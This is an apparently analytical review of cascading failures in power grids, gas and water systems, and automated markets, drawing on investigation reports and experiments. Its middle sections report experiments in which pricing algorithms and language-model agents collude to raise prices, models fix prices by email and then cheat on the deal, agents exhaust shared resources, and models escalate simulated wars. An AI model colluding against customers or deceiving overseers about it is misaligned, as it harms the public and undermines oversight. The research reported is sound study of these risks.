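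These figures come from extending a trend beyond the evidence. Carreras and colleagues note that no blackout has come close to covering a whole interconnected grid, and that in theory the chance of one could be much lower than the trend suggests, or higher. Studies of local distribution networks face the same problem. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) explains that if α is 1 or less and blackout sizes have no upper limit, the average cost is infinite, so an average from a few years of data can be badly misleading. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet, and that extending the trend to that size is uncertain but better than ignoring such a blackout.

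A blackout that spreads from line to line, however, stops at the edge of the connected grid. This limit matters for existential risk because even a power law that perfectly fit blackout sizes in western North America would give no information about the chance that every grid in the world fails. A worldwide failure would need a different cause, such as an attack, a solar storm or a shared flaw, and its probability has to be estimated from other evidence.

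Researchers also disagree about what produces the heavy tail. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras and colleagues reported similar patterns in several countries and suggested that people design and run grids close to a critical point, much as a sandpile stays close to an avalanche. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen objected that the intervals between blackouts did not fit this account and that blackouts had a seasonal pattern. Carreras, Newman and Dobson replied in 2016 that a slowly changing rate of random triggers explains the intervals, and that the timing of triggers is separate from how far a failure spreads. If grids do settle near a critical point, some measures that prevent small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

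### Repair, manual operation and deaths

Buldyrev's calculation ends when no more nodes fail, and a failed node never returns. The model would be far too pessimistic as a description of recovery, because *P* = 0 solves its equation for every value of *p*, including 1. Two fully repaired networks would stay dark forever, since each would need the other to be working first. Engineers can avoid this by starting some power stations without outside electricity, which Parshani's version would represent as nodes that need no partner. But neither version accounts for how many crews and spare parts a country has, or whether the crews can reach the damage, and these factors decided whether the region recovered in the repair-backlog example.

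The simplest models also leave out manual operation, so a pump fails when its computer fails, even if someone could open the valve by hand. The current-flow model of Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack does approximate how automatic controls and operators rebalance supply and demand, but they acknowledge that every such model simplifies what operators do. Buldyrev's model does not specify how long a round lasts. Nobody could intervene if each of the 15 rounds in the slow cascade took a second, but if each took an hour, staff could disconnect the two networks or bring in generators before the final drop. Modellers therefore have to find out from real equipment whether the coupling is tight.

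None of these models includes people's need for water, food or medicine. Their outputs are the share of nodes in a giant component, the number of failed banks or the megawatts lost. Some places may still have electricity when the share of working nodes is zero, since a hospital with its own generator would count as failed once it lost its connection to the main grid. To estimate deaths, a modeller would have to add how long each service stays down, how much food, fuel and clean water people have stored, and how much of the work they can do by hand. Duration is probably the most important of these and among the least well measured. Carreras, Newman and Dobson left it out of their main analysis because the records were too poor.

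## Experiments with algorithms that interact

The power lines and banks in those models follow fixed rules, but many programs that now set prices or trade shares learn and change their behaviour in response to one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which such programs competed as sellers in a simulated market. They learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not exchange messages.

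### How the programs set prices

Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only the prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations. For each situation the program kept a score for every price it might charge next, or 3,375 scores in all. A score estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updated the one score it had just tried out:

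$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \delta\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

Here π is the profit the program has just earned and *Q*<sub>next</sub> is the best score available in the new situation. The weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. The learning rate, α, determines how far a single result moves the score, and was 0.15 in the runs that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The programs began by choosing prices at random and increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

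Such a program is an agent in the technical sense that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because it would have learned different prices if prices had affected profit differently. But it is only a table of numbers, with no information about customers, the law or what a competitor is.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0, the profit under normal competition, to 100 per cent, the profit if a monopolist owned all the firms. The programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the runs they examined closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

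High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To test this, the researchers took control of one program for one period and made it cut its price. The other program then cut its price too, and both returned to the old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first earned less profit than if it had left its price alone. Such retaliation requires programs to remember past prices and give some weight to future profits. Programs without a memory priced almost competitively, and when δ was only 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16 per cent.

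### An example with two sellers

Suppose that 100 customers each choose between seller A, seller B and buying nothing, and that each item costs the seller $1. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the number who buy from A is

$$q_A = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_A)}}{e^{4(2-p_A)} + e^{4(2-p_B)} + 1}$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two prices. If both sellers charge $1.78, a price on which the programs often settled, each sells about 41 items and makes 78 cents on each.

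| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Prices the programs learned | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 | $32.30 |
| A cuts its price | $1.58 | $1.78 | $35.46 | $21.43 |
| The next period | $1.55 | $1.54 | $24.93 | $25.48 |
| One monopolist owns both | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |

The prices in the fourth row are the average responses that Calvano and colleagues recorded for a cut of this size. If A cuts its price, it gains $3.16 in the first period, loses $7.37 in the next, and loses more before prices recover. So neither seller has a reason to cut. Customers pay 21 per cent more than they would under competition, and the number who buy anything falls from 94 to 83.

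### Whether the effect needs too many rounds

At mid-range settings, the programs took an average of about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each price lasted five minutes. Critics also argued that a competitor could easily exploit such a program, so firms would be unlikely to adopt one. The simulated market was also simpler than a real one. When an extra firm entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent.

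Calvano and colleagues replied that prices began to rise long before the programs had finished learning. The objection about time is weaker still for language models, because a firm can use one without training it for its own market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 control of each firm in the same two-firm simulated market. In every period the model saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a computer program.

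The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, which differed by only a sentence or two, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version repeated that profit mattered most and led to profits close to the monopoly level. The other mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales and led to lower prices, though these were still above the competitive level.

A possible reason is that some of the models' notes contained warnings against starting a price war. To test the effect of these warnings, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with one of them. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's profit margin. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

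In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was still above the competitive level, at $27.19, or 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. GPT-4 had come closer to the monopoly level.

When the two firms used different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. This suggests a limit on how high prices would stay. A firm that tested both versions against such a competitor would have a reason to switch to the one that mentions undercutting, and prices would fall somewhat if both firms did.

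Sellers can also limit competition by dividing up the market. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which had them sell several products and choose quantities instead of prices.

### Trading programs

In financial markets a period can last a fraction of a second, so even algorithms that learn slowly might have enough time. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models speculators who have private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price, which reveals the information to others. Speculators therefore earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each is tempted to trade more than the others. When the researchers replaced the speculators with learning programs, the programs kept profits above the competitive level "without agreement,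 communication, or intent". Market prices also became less informative, which harms everyone who relies on them.

Dou and colleagues identified two mechanisms, which Fair Observer summarises. In one, the programs learn to punish a trader that departs from the cautious pattern, much as the pricing programs did. In the other, they share learning biases and so make the same mistakes. This mechanism needs no retaliation and resembles a common-cause failure.

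Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement and so requires intent. This is a fair point about the word and could matter in court, but the claim about diffuse risk does not depend on any agreement. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a simulated market. A real market would include people and many kinds of program, some of which might profit by breaking the pattern.

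### Petrol stations in Germany

The best test of whether the laboratory effect appears in real markets comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Without a list of the stations that used it, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour typical of such software. Most of these changes came around 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the paper uses adoption by a station's headquarters, which depends less on local conditions, to help isolate the software's effect.

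Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. In a December 2020 version of the study, they reported that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and that where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, and so should a station whose only competitor had not adopted it.

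*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a rise of 28 per cent in two-station markets, but that figure comes from an earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues, not from the published article. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, concluded more cautiously that the software "may have softened competition". The researchers could not inspect the programs, so the study does not establish that the programs learned to retaliate. But it does make the laboratory results hard to dismiss as a product of artificial conditions.

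### Other ways for groups of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as the pricing programs did.

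The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, and small changes in how they are connected may have large effects. Competition may favour harmful behaviour, and agents that adapt to one another may set off feedback loops. Agents may be unable to make promises that others can trust. A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers may exploit the links between them.

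The report's example of miscoordination involves cars that have to make way for an ambulance. One language model was trained on American rules, under which drivers move to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The untrained models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, but the trained pair failed in 31. Each rule was sensible but incompatible with the other, so a simple remedy would be for all the cars on a road to follow the same one. According to the report, miscoordination should decline as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse with more capable models because those problems arise partly from the agents' goals.

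### Agents that share a limited resource

Many experiments on conflict use a shared resource that everyone can exhaust. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The agents choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. If each catches 10 tons a month, the lake stays full. If each tries to catch 12, the lake is empty in the third month, and each agent gets 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

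Piatti and colleagues also ran versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, eight never sustained a resource for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53 per cent of its runs. Adding a newcomer instructed to pursue only its own profit reduced this to 33 per cent. The agents overused the resource more often when they could not talk to each other.

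These models are now old, and the stronger ones generally did better in this experiment. Some of the failures also seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. The agents did significantly better when the researchers added a sentence that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes as telling them the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount.

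*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language-model agents each manage an electricity user with surplus power by day and a need for power at night. They share a reserve that refills under moderate use and deteriorates if they withdraw too much. The agents have instructions to maintain their own supply but not to protect the reserve. Their repeated withdrawals could drain it, leaving them unable to maintain their own supply. This resembles the earlier example of a hundred factory schedulers, except that these agents could in principle have worked out the consequences. However, the experiment is a simplified game without the operators and protective equipment of a real grid.

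*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a military simulation in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, even though peaceful options were available, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Critch's story of a flash war depends on similar behaviour, but the simulation does not show that a government would let a model carry out its threats.

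### Simulated businesses in 2026

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has language models run competing vending machines in a simulated market. The agents can email one another, so they can make explicit agreements, which the pricing programs could not do. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models paid $1.50 for a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

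The models colluded by agreeing to overcharge customers, then came into conflict when one cheated the others. At first the cheating saved customers only a cent. It might protect them better in a market with more sellers or larger price cuts.

Behaviour differed between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 4.8 decided in one run not to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". A model may find it easier to justify misconduct if it does not think real people are affected, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, so the tests could overstate how often models would collude in a real business. But they do show that a developer's choices affect the result, which is some reason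 to think developers could reduce the problem.

### How large and how lasting the harm is

The pricing and trading experiments show that programs can harm people even when the programs have no agreement and nobody intends the harm. The harm is limited. Customers pay more, some go without a product, and investors trade at worse prices. Programs could do much more damage by exhausting a shared resource, but so far they have exhausted one only in simulations that the researchers could restart. None of the experiments involved a good that people need to survive or gave a government the chance to intervene.

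In one test, Calvano and colleagues separated pairs of programs that had learned to keep prices high and matched each program with a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose again to somewhat below its original level. The new pairs needed less than a tenth of the time that the first pairs had taken. The harm therefore returned after a disruption, which is a small laboratory version of the robustness that Critch claimed for the production web. But people could still end the high prices, for example by requiring programs that do not base their prices on a competitor's past prices.

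To do this, regulators would first have to detect the problem. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these programs don't make any. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators can demand a pricing program and test it in a copy of the market, which they could not do with a human manager. A language model is hard to judge by its answers, so investigators would have to watch the prices it sets. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. Firms may also be unable to shift the blame to the model, since a US Justice Department official said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

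People have managed fisheries and pastures for centuries without destroying them, and some of their methods could work for software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists monitoring, enforceable quotas, and penalties that increase with repeated violations. It also explains that the quotas have to bind every agent that can reach the resource, because if only one owner's agent holds back, its competitors take what it leaves.

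## Records of failures in electricity, gas and water networks

Simulations leave out much of what determines whether a real grid recovers, such as what the operators notice and whether the telephones work. Official investigations record these details. Four such investigations cover failures that began with a stalled program in Ohio, a broken lightning arrestor in Virginia, rising voltage in Spain and ice in Texas.

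### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Its operators relied on a program that alerted them whenever important equipment changed state. Shortly after 14:14, the program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The operators got no warning that it had stalled. The server running the program failed at 14:41 and passed the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still not working, and the technicians did not check with the operators.

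Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and switched off. None of the lines was overloaded, and one was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated limit. A neighbouring company had already telephoned about a brief fault on one of them, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his system showed nothing wrong. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but one of its analysts had turned off the automatic trigger for a monitoring program while repairing the program, then went to lunch, forgetting to turn the trigger back on.

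Each lost line pushed more current onto the others. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected although nothing had touched it. The failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Some parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

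Operators had about an hour to prevent the blackout. At 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, and even later the operators could have cut off some customers to protect the rest. Carlsmith expects people to notice and contain a failing system, but in Ohio the tool that operators used to notice problems failed first.

### How correct devices can bring down a grid

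The relay that disconnected the Sammis-Star line worked as its designers intended. A relay of this type divides the voltage on a line by the current flowing through it:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit draws a large current and pulls down the voltage, so *Z* falls and the relay disconnects the line. But a heavy load on a weakened grid has the same effect. If voltage drops to 80 per cent of normal while the current doubles, *Z* falls to 40 per cent of normal, much as it would during a short circuit some distance away. Many relays on other lines reacted to similar readings that afternoon, which sped up the cascade.

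Such decisions can add up to a collapse. Suppose five power lines supply a city. Each carries 75 megawatts and has a relay that disconnects it above 100. If one line fails, the other four carry about 94 megawatts each and stay on. If a second fails, the remaining three carry 125 each, so their relays disconnect them and the city goes dark. Each relay protected its own line from damage. Someone who could see all five lines would have cut off a fifth of the city's demand to keep the last three within their limits. Equipment can do this automatically when voltage falls. Modelling by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force suggests that such equipment in northeast Ohio might have prevented the later overloads.

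Removing the relays would be worse, because overloads can damage lines and generators, and repairing them takes far longer than closing a switch. Protective disconnection therefore tends to make blackouts larger but shorter, and duration matters more than size for the collapse pathway.

Two protective schemes that work well separately can also work badly together. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a power line in northern Virginia. Switches at each end of the line disconnected it and then tried three times to reconnect it, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the grid. The fault was permanent, so voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a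 tenth of a second.

Some nearby data centres had equipment that counted voltage dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three dips in a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, from 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. A sudden loss of demand raises a grid's frequency and voltage, and operators had to switch off equipment to bring the voltage down. The event did little harm because all the lost demand came from data centres, which had their own power.

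NERC warned that the risk could grow quickly as companies built more data centres. On 22 July 2026, a line in the same region broke, and data centres drawing nearly 4,000 megawatts disconnected from the grid. In preliminary findings presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion, trace the break to an overheated connection, apparently caused by badly tightened bolts. Data centres drawing nearly 3,000 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused roughly 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. All the grid's protection systems worked as designed. Operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

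A PJM official said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after such a routine fault, PJM reported. Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable rules for these sites by the end of 2026. Those rules will not specify what voltage dips a data centre must tolerate. NERC is likely to add that requirement in 2027, three years after the first event.

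### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to find out why. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Both steps also raised the voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants absorbed it in proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell shortly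 after 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

The collapse then took less than half a minute:

1. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation.
2. The voltage rose further. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz that were producing 727 megawatts disconnected.
3. Within two seconds, wind and solar plants in several provinces took off another 928 megawatts.
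4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula. Automatic defences cut off customers as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

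Some of the devices were not set correctly. The panel found generators that disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others that disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Even the correct settings left little margin, since Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that level. The panel could not explain every early disconnection. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that some of the Spanish records were missing.

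Too little automation also contributed to the failure. Spain had shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low. Only about 58 per cent of the capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic switching, and its simulations showed that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade.

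### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021, when extreme cold damaged its gas and electricity supplies at once. Its power plants burned gas, and its gas industry used electricity. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) describes how some gas wells froze or lost power, while owners closed others to prevent freezing. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. Wind turbines iced up, and power plants of every kind froze or ran short of fuel.

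Just after midnight on 15 February, the frequency of the Texas grid began to fall because demand was exceeding supply. Operators ordered local companies to cut off customers, but more plants failed and the frequency kept dropping. It fell below a level at which, after nine minutes, protective relays would disconnect about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The operators ordered more cuts, and the frequency recovered after just over four minutes.

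Some of those cuts made the shortage worse by stopping gas facilities that supplied power plants, which then produced less electricity. This is the mutual dependence that Buldyrev's model describes, but in Texas the main cause was the cold, which disrupted both networks directly, and their dependence on each other added to its effects. Frozen equipment at power plants caused 44.2 per cent of generator failures across the affected region. Gas supply problems of all kinds accounted for another 27.3 per cent, and many of those began with frozen wells.

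During the 2021 winter storm, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most because of the power cuts. They died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and illnesses that the cold worsened. The state's official count later rose to 246, according to PS-Wiki's *2021 Texas Winter Storm*.

Water supplies also failed as pipes burst and pressure dropped where pumps had no electricity. Authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. The damage also spread through trade, because Texas has nearly three-quarters of US capacity for basic chemicals and as much as 80 per cent of it was out of action after the storm. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the state's economy lost $80 billion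 to $130 billion.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot start by themselves after a total blackout. Operators begin with a "black start" at a station that can start without outside power, often a hydroelectric plant, because it needs little electricity to get its turbines turning. They use its power to energise a line to a second station and start that one. Then they reconnect customers in small groups, because too much or too little demand can shut down a small system. This creates an electrical island, a working area separate from the rest of the grid. Finally, operators synchronise neighbouring islands and join them.

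Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still working. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, operators used hydroelectric plants in the two countries and, as ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* notes, power from France and Morocco. Portugal reconnected to the European system at 18:36 through a line from Spain. Operators had fully restored Portugal's grid by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00.

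Parts of the restart plans also failed under this severe test. Operators failed to build islands in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine lists several reasons for delays. Some black-start units were hard to start. Small solar installations, which operators could neither see nor control, upset the balance of the islands. The transmission operators' own telephone systems kept working, but those of some power plants and local distribution companies failed.

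To make restarts more reliable, the panel recommends that operators make realistic black-start tests compulsory at least every three years, and vary the type of generator and the demand it has to supply. A station that can start with no customers to serve may still be unable to support an island. The panel also recommends joint exercises, because misunderstandings between companies can delay a restart. It wants communications that do not use public networks to have at least 24 hours of backup power. That would have been enough for the 16-hour restart in 2025, but not for the four days that parts of the United States waited in 2003.

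A total blackout in Texas would have been harder to reverse. The state could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts from other grids, and its operators would have had to restart frozen power plants while the gas industry also had no electricity. Grid operators in the states to the north and east faced the same storm but could import much more power, and one of them imported nearly 13,000 megawatts on 15 February. These imports are a real example of the outside help described in the repair-backlog example.

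### How far AI runs grids and water systems

None of the four failures depended on AI making decisions. They resulted from simple rules, ordinary software, weather and human mistakes. AI could change this pattern because companies now use it in many of the same control rooms. Its most established role is advisory. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* reports that utilities use it to forecast demand. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes a wider range of uses among infrastructure operators, from displays that help staff interpret sensor data to real-time management of electricity demand. In the newest use, groups of AI agents help staff make decisions. These uses differ greatly in risk. A poor forecast costs money and leaves time for correction, but a program that adjusts demand in real time is part of the control loop.

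The most recent broad assessment is *Load-Bearing*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US grid and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and created security problems that they still struggle with. They expect the consequences to be worse this time. An AI model that fails at a bank may send a customer a mistaken fraud alert, but one that fails in a water company's control system may cut off the water supply.

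AI also depends on infrastructure, because it runs in data centres that need electricity, water and communications. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption at data centres could set off failures in other critical systems. Data centres in Northern Virginia have already disturbed the grid there, when equipment that protected their computers passed the problem on to the grid's other users. If a utility balanced its grid with software running in those data centres, backup generators would keep the software running at the start of a blackout. In a long blackout, the generators could run out of fuel before the grid was working again, and the software would stop.

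Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff gradually, "leaving fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". Whether this matters depends on how much time people have to act. In Spain the final collapse took seconds, so more staff could have done little to stop it. In Texas people had nine minutes and used them well. During the restart people had hours, and they had to judge which lines to energise and whom to reconnect. A utility that replaced these people might see no difference in a normal year and notice the loss only when it had to restart the grid. Pendleton and colleagues call for safeguards to be put in place while they are still affordable.

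### Why each failure stopped

The four events support an important part of the diffuse claim. Failures spread through automatic equipment, often while each device was working correctly, and crossed from electricity into gas, water, transport and communications. But each event stayed within a region, and all the disruptions ended within days except the rolling blackouts in Ontario.

| Event | Time people had to act | What limited the damage |
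|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour, then a few minutes | Stronger lines nearby, and areas that broke away with enough power of their own |
| Texas, 2021 | Nine minutes at the worst point | Operators who cut off customers |
| Virginia, 2024 | Less than a minute and a half during the faults | Backup power at the data centres, and operators who lowered the voltage |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Less than 90 seconds | Disconnection from France |

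Luck played some part in limiting these failures, especially in Texas, but the 2003 and 2025 blackouts stopped spreading mostly for physical reasons. An electrical disturbance weakens as it travels, and areas with many high-voltage lines can absorb it. Automatic disconnection spread these blackouts but also stopped them at the border, because a disturbance cannot pass between two regions once the lines between them have disconnected. Most of New England kept its power in 2003 because it separated from the failing area with enough generation to meet its needs. ENTSO-E reports that the 2025 blackout caused no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

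A flaw in software that many grids shared would affect distant grids as much as nearby ones. If it left every region without a working neighbour, each would have to restart using its own black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid. In Spain, some of these stations were hard to start even on a mild spring day. But the equipment would probably survive if the relays still worked, and staff could start it once they had removed or bypassed the faulty software. This does not show how people would fare if restoring power took months.

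People repaired these failures much faster than they learned from them. The 2021 crisis was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered power supplies in the region. After the first, in 2011, FERC and NERC advised power plants to prepare for winter, but 26 generating units in Texas still had no winter plan a decade later. Of the generators that failed because of freezing, 81 per cent did so at temperatures they were specified to withstand. The panel investigating the Iberian blackout found that its causes closely resembled those of a failure in southeastern Europe the year before.

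## Records of failures in automated financial markets

Financial markets can fail much faster than power grids and also recover faster. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes, with no news to explain it, and regained most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" as an example of harm that nobody is accountable for. Exchanges record the time of every order, so researchers have studied the event to the millisecond, but they still disagree about its cause.

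### The flash crash, minute by minute

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main account at length.

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day, and offers to buy were becoming scarce. At 14:32, New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program with a target of selling 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

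The rule treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be about 900. If fast traders then doubled the volume by reselling to each other, the target would rise to about 1,800, although no new long-term buyer had arrived.

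Fast traders bought many of the contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues identify 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly but hold little at any time. These accounts made up about 29 per cent of the day's volume but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they soon had to resell what they bought. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares at the same time, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

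| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 14:41 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 14:45:28 | Offers to buy have dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini's price steadies and then rises |
| 14:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, trade at one cent, down from $39.98 three minutes earlier. A minute later they are back at $39.51 |
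| 15:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the fall |

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the Accenture prices and also mentions that Apple shares briefly sold for almost $100,000 each. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 14:40.

By the time of the pause, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the E-minis traded that day. It sold most of the rest while prices were recovering. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, because the market absorbed the second half once buyers had returned.

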